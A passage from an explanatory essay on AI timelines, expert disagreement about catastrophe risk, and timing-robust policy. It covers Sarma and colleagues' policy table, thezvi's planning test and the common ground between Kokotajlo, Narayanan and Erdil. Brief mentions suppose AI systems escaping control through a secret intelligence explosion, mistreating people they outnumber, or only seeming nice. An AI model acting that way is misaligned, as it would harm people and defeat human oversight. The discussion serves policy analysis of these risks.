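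The 2023 project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how typical their reasons were. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the experts fell into two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

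Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read about it. A survey taken at one moment can't show which is true. An expert might also have good reasons to think superhuman AI is too far off to bother reading about, and that belief would explain both the lack of reading and the lack of concern. According to Field's paper, though, roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI, so low concern isn't universal among researchers.

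### Policies that do not need an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting policies by how much they depend on the date. Some are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts into government, testing AI systems, tracking their abilities and keeping forums open for international talks. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI arrives early, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it arrives late. Anyone who proposes a policy that depends on the date should say which date they are assuming and when they will check that assumption again.

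They also match different areas of policy to different kinds of evidence.

| Area | What should guide the timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI systems can demonstrably do, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, skills and computing infrastructure | No particular date | These take years to build, and stopping and starting is costly |
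| Help for workers | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can adjust the help as the effects appear |

They recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines for security and safety, because building a testing laboratory too early would do much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous ability. The timing of help for workers is less flexible than the table suggests, because governments need years to pass laws and set up retraining. A sudden wave of automation could overwhelm them if they started only after people lost their jobs.

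Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider late dates: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to such events. AI has already passed professional exams and made tests obsolete that experts expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The drawback of this flexibility is that a government that has promised only to reconsider can still decide to do nothing.

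thezvi applies a blunter test. A plan that needs more time than superhuman AI in 2027 would allow is not a good plan, and neither is one that falls apart if superhuman AI takes longer. He adds that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if companies build it in 2027. By his test, then, any acceptable plan has to include a way of gaining time.

#### Agreement between people with different dates

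Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, disagree about almost everything to do with speed. In November 2025, five months after their debate, they and their co-authors nevertheless published a joint essay on their common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that outside auditing of AI companies is useful. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

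The joint essay also says that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but they don't claim that very capable machines would be harmless if they came soon. Much of their disagreement with Kokotajlo is therefore about what will arrive and when.

Erdil and Kokotajlo reached a similar position in the November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel. Kokotajlo put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put them around 20%. They agreed that these odds are not hugely different and that society needs a sensible plan in either case. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty.

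The arithmetic supports them on planning. If the AI would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe once it arrived, Kokotajlo's probability of at least 50% gives a risk of at least 2.5%, and Erdil's of about 20% gives about 1%. Both are at least a hundred times the 1-in-10,000 limit. The difference matters only for policies that are justified at 50% but not at 20%. Testing AI systems is cheap enough to be justified at either probability, but a long pause in AI development might be justified only at the higher one.

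Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument from the discussion is that if companies paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake, which could be true however likely an explosion is. Agreeing on a date also wouldn't resolve his disagreement with Kokotajlo about how well AI systems would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, or about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.
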